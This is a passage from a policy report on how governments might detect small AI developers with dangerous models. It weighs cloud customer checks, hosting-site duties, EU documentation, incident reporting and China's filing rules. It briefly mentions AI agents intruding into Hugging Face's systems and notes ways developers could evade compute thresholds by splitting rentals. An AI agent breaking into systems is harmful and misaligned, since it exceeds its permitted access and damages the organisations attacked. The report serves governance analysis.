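With these invented numbers, a frontier company gets two and a half years of one person's work and a small developer gets a week. Any realistic numbers would show a similar contrast. At $200,000 per official, the larger office would cost $40 million a year, four times CAISI's budget, not including the cost of looking for developers who did not report.

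Most of that work would be wasted. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 developers have built something dangerous, and reviewers correctly flag nine of them but also flag 2 per cent of the others by mistake. The office would then have about 209 flagged developers, about 200 of them harmless. Reviewing a random 500 developers a year would take only 10 officials, but each dangerous developer would have a 95 per cent chance of not being reviewed in any given year.

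Governments have tried or considered several cheaper substitutes.

| Substitute | What it could catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Large training runs on rented chips | Small runs, most adaptation of existing models, and chips the developer owns | Customers' privacy; paperwork for providers |
| Duties on hosting sites | Popular models that anyone can download | Private copies and models offered only as a service | Wrongful removals |
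| Documentation duties, as in the EU | Basic facts about developers who try to comply | Dangerous abilities; developers who ignore the law | Small for each developer |
| Reports from victims and users | Harm from any developer's model | Danger before harm; attacks nobody traces to a model | Low, but reports come late |
| Filing before launch, as in China | Services offered to the public | Research, internal use and private copies | Delay and censorship |

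### Asking cloud providers about their customers

Banks have to know who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme for companies that rent out AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and others, describes cloud providers as intermediaries that could keep records, verify what customers report and sometimes help enforce the rules. A provider can often recognise a large training run from the number of chips, how long they run and how much data passes between them, without reading the customer's code.

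What such checks would reveal depends on where a government sets the limit. To perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, a customer needs

10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3,200 chips.

A rule for anyone renting 1,000 chips would cover this customer and might reveal a start-up no official had heard of. But a run of 10^23 operations needs only 32 chips over the same period. The distillation example above needs eight chips for less than three days, so a provider could not tell it apart from thousands of ordinary jobs.

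A customer could also avoid the limit by renting 800 chips from each of four providers, although splitting the run would make it slower and harder to manage. Providers could detect this only by pooling their records. A developer that buys its own chips avoids the checks altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce an agreement on AI, concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the task most likely to fail as thresholds come down.

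American law has so far focused more on where customers come from than on what they train. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities. Providers would also have had to report foreigners training large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. A domestic start-up would not have appeared in those reports. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

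Later measures have focused on China. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that an American supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use its chips to train models for a Chinese company. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

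A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from going to third countries to rent chips they cannot buy. Data centres now have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but an Indian or French developer can rent the same chips without anyone asking what they are for.

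Some of the industry would accept broader checks. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, December 2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, can afford a department to do this, but smaller competitors may not be able to.

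The best version is probably the narrow one that *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues) recommended to the White House, with checks only on purchases "above some very large size". These checks would find medium-sized developers, wherever they come from, that a law based on revenue or spending would miss, but they would do almost nothing about people who adapt existing models.

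### What hosting sites could do

A site such as Hugging Face is a better place to look for adapted models, at least public ones. It has data on which models people download most and, often, which original model each one came from. A law could exempt the great majority of models and require the site to collect a verified name and basic safety test results for any model with more than, say, 100,000 downloads a month.

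The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting sites to let people report illegal content, and to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. But a model that gives good advice about viruses is not illegal in itself, so a site may have no duty to act on it.

Officials can also download open-weight models and test them without asking anybody, which they can't do with closed ones. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. If each test took 40 hours, four officials could test 200 popular models a year. That would be a much better use of their time than reading forms from 10,000 developers, because the tests would cover the models most people use and would not depend on what the developer had noticed.

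The drawback is that by the time a model is popular enough to test, thousands of people have copies. A site can delete its own copy but not the others, as Meta found when users spread LLaMA's weights. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards for private use also has no reason to upload the result.

### What Europe's lighter duties have produced

The EU asks only for a copyright policy and a summary of training data from small developers who release free, open-source models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply.

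Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs of a response on Hugging Face a month later. They searched more than 4.2 million cards, the pages on which people describe their models, datasets and demonstration programs. Two people read every possible match and discarded the false ones, many of which concerned a language whose international code is "aia". They found 1,394 cards that really mentioned the AI Act, or

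1,394 / 4,200,000 ≈ 0.033%.

Of those, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two saying that the model complied or that users were responsible for obeying the law. In nine, the owners argued that the Act did not apply. One of these owners treated 10^23 operations as a limit set by the Act, although the figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

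This does not measure how many developers comply. Most people on the site probably have no duties under these provisions, because they have published a dataset, a demonstration or a minor variation on another model. Others may have complied without naming the Act, or written about it in a language other than English. The study is better evidence of what officials could learn from reading the cards. A third of the models had no card. An earlier study, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements and found that they usually covered technical details but largely left out safety.

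Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that hosting sites should check automatically whether a model needs documentation and prompt the owner to supply it. This would be cheap and probably produce many more completed model cards. But the EU's basic duties concern copyright and training data, so officials could not use even a perfect set of cards to identify which models can help someone break into a hospital's computer systems.

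### Reports from victims and users

Anyone who finds or is harmed by a dangerous model can report it, regardless of who made it. Hugging Face found the July intrusion in its own systems, and it could have done so even if the agents had belonged to a small developer instead of OpenAI.

Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used an AI model, though, let alone which one. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, hospitals, power companies and other important organisations already have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. Adding a question about signs of AI use would add very little work, and investigators could compare the answers to look for patterns that no single victim would notice.

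Officials can also watch for unusual changes in public data. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after the announcement of Claude Mythos as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale. A similar jump with no new frontier model to explain it might suggest that the ability had spread, but it would not identify who had it.

Other users have been poor inspectors. Among more than a million discussions on Hugging Face, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 that alleged a breach of the AI Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three. Owners hid two of the discussions. Most of the remaining complaints were about licences and copyright, which outsiders can check by reading a page. Few users have the skill or equipment to test whether a model is dangerous.

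Cross-border reporting is weaker still. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, examined public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. If a model made in one country attacks a company in another, the victim's report may never reach anyone who can question the developer.

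### China's filing system

China learns about AI developers by making some of them file with the government before they launch. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95 per cent on questions the model should refuse.

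By the end of 2024 the administration had accepted filings for 302 services. That year, another 105 applications that used an already filed model completed a simpler registration with local authorities. This lighter route is sensible for small companies, since officials have already examined the underlying model. It also gives officials a list of who is using which model, which no American agency has.

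China's system works partly because the authorities can take an unfiled service offline. An American rule that made developers wait for approval before offering a chatbot would be much more likely to conflict with the First Amendment than one that required a confidential report. The Chinese tests also mostly cover political and social content, so a model could pass them and still be good at hacking.

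Even in China, the government can't see most small-scale development. The rules exempt companies and researchers who don't offer their model to the public, so a laboratory can use a powerful model internally without filing, and so can anyone who downloads open weights for private use. There are also only a few hundred filings, compared with three million models.

### Privacy and open research

Each of these substitutes involves monitoring people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Customer checks make a cloud company collect information for the state, and the list of who rents chips could reveal a start-up's plans or the identity of a dissident running a translation service. If banking is a guide, such a system might also produce a great deal of information. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, partly because a firm can get into trouble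 for reporting too little but rarely for reporting too much.

This objection becomes more serious as the limit falls. Renting 3,200 chips for 90 days costs about $14 million at the assumed price, and a customer who spends that much can hardly expect to remain anonymous. At 32 chips the bill is about $140,000, and the checks would start to cover university departments. A rule strict enough to catch the distillation example would apply to anyone with $1,000 to spend.

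Complete visibility would be far more intrusive. *The Closing Window* considers what governments would need to stop people from building and using dangerous models. Once such a model existed, they would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. As one way to enforce limits on research, the paper suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. A government might accept this in an extreme emergency, but it is a lot of surveillance to find a handful of dangerous developers among thousands.

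Researchers also object to fining sites that host dangerous models. People outside the large companies depend on open weights to study how models work, and some safety researchers deliberately train models to deceive or misbehave so that they can learn to detect such behavior. A site that risked a fine for every dangerous model would probably delete these researchers' models too. The law could exempt research, but someone would then have to decide who counts as a researcher, and a student without a university post might not qualify.

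These objections are strong enough to rule out general monitoring of small developers. They apply much less to checks on very large chip rentals or to government tests of popular models, which involve few people and no private data beyond a customer's identity.

### Building defences before a capability spreads

If governments cannot watch everyone who will eventually have a dangerous capability, they can use what they learn from the first companies to have it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better methods let more people reach a given level of ability, but also let the biggest spenders go further. New dangers should therefore usually appear first at the companies with the most computing power, and everyone else can use a report from one of those companies to prepare.

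Officials would not need to know who will misuse a capability later. A hospital that has patched a software flaw is safer from every attacker who relies on it, including one in a country with no reporting law. A company that sells custom-made DNA can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence without knowing which model helped the customer design it.

How well this works depends on how long a capability takes to spread. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to when small developers can obtain a capability. The table shows how many months of exposure remain if defenders start work on the day a frontier model comes out, based on assumed times for completing that work.

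| Defence | Months needed | Exposure if the ability spreads in 14 months | In 7 months | In 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw in software | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make DNA sellers screen their orders | 18 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Replace vulnerable encryption | 36 | 22 | 29 | 32 |

In a case like Mythos Preview, a report at the start of internal use would add at least six weeks to the seven months. The extra time is useful, but a defence that takes three years would still be too late. Governments should start on the slow defences now, without waiting for a company to report that they are necessary.

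The time available may also be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. General benchmarks do not show that it was equally good at hacking, so Amodei may still have been right.

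Some dangers have no obvious defence, even with long notice. *The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate AI research could speed up the development of better methods just by running, which takes far fewer chips than training. No patch would stop its owners from using it to build something worse. If a capability spreads in ten weeks, even a prompt report from a frontier company would probably not leave time to pass a law, though it would leave time to fix software and warn hospitals.
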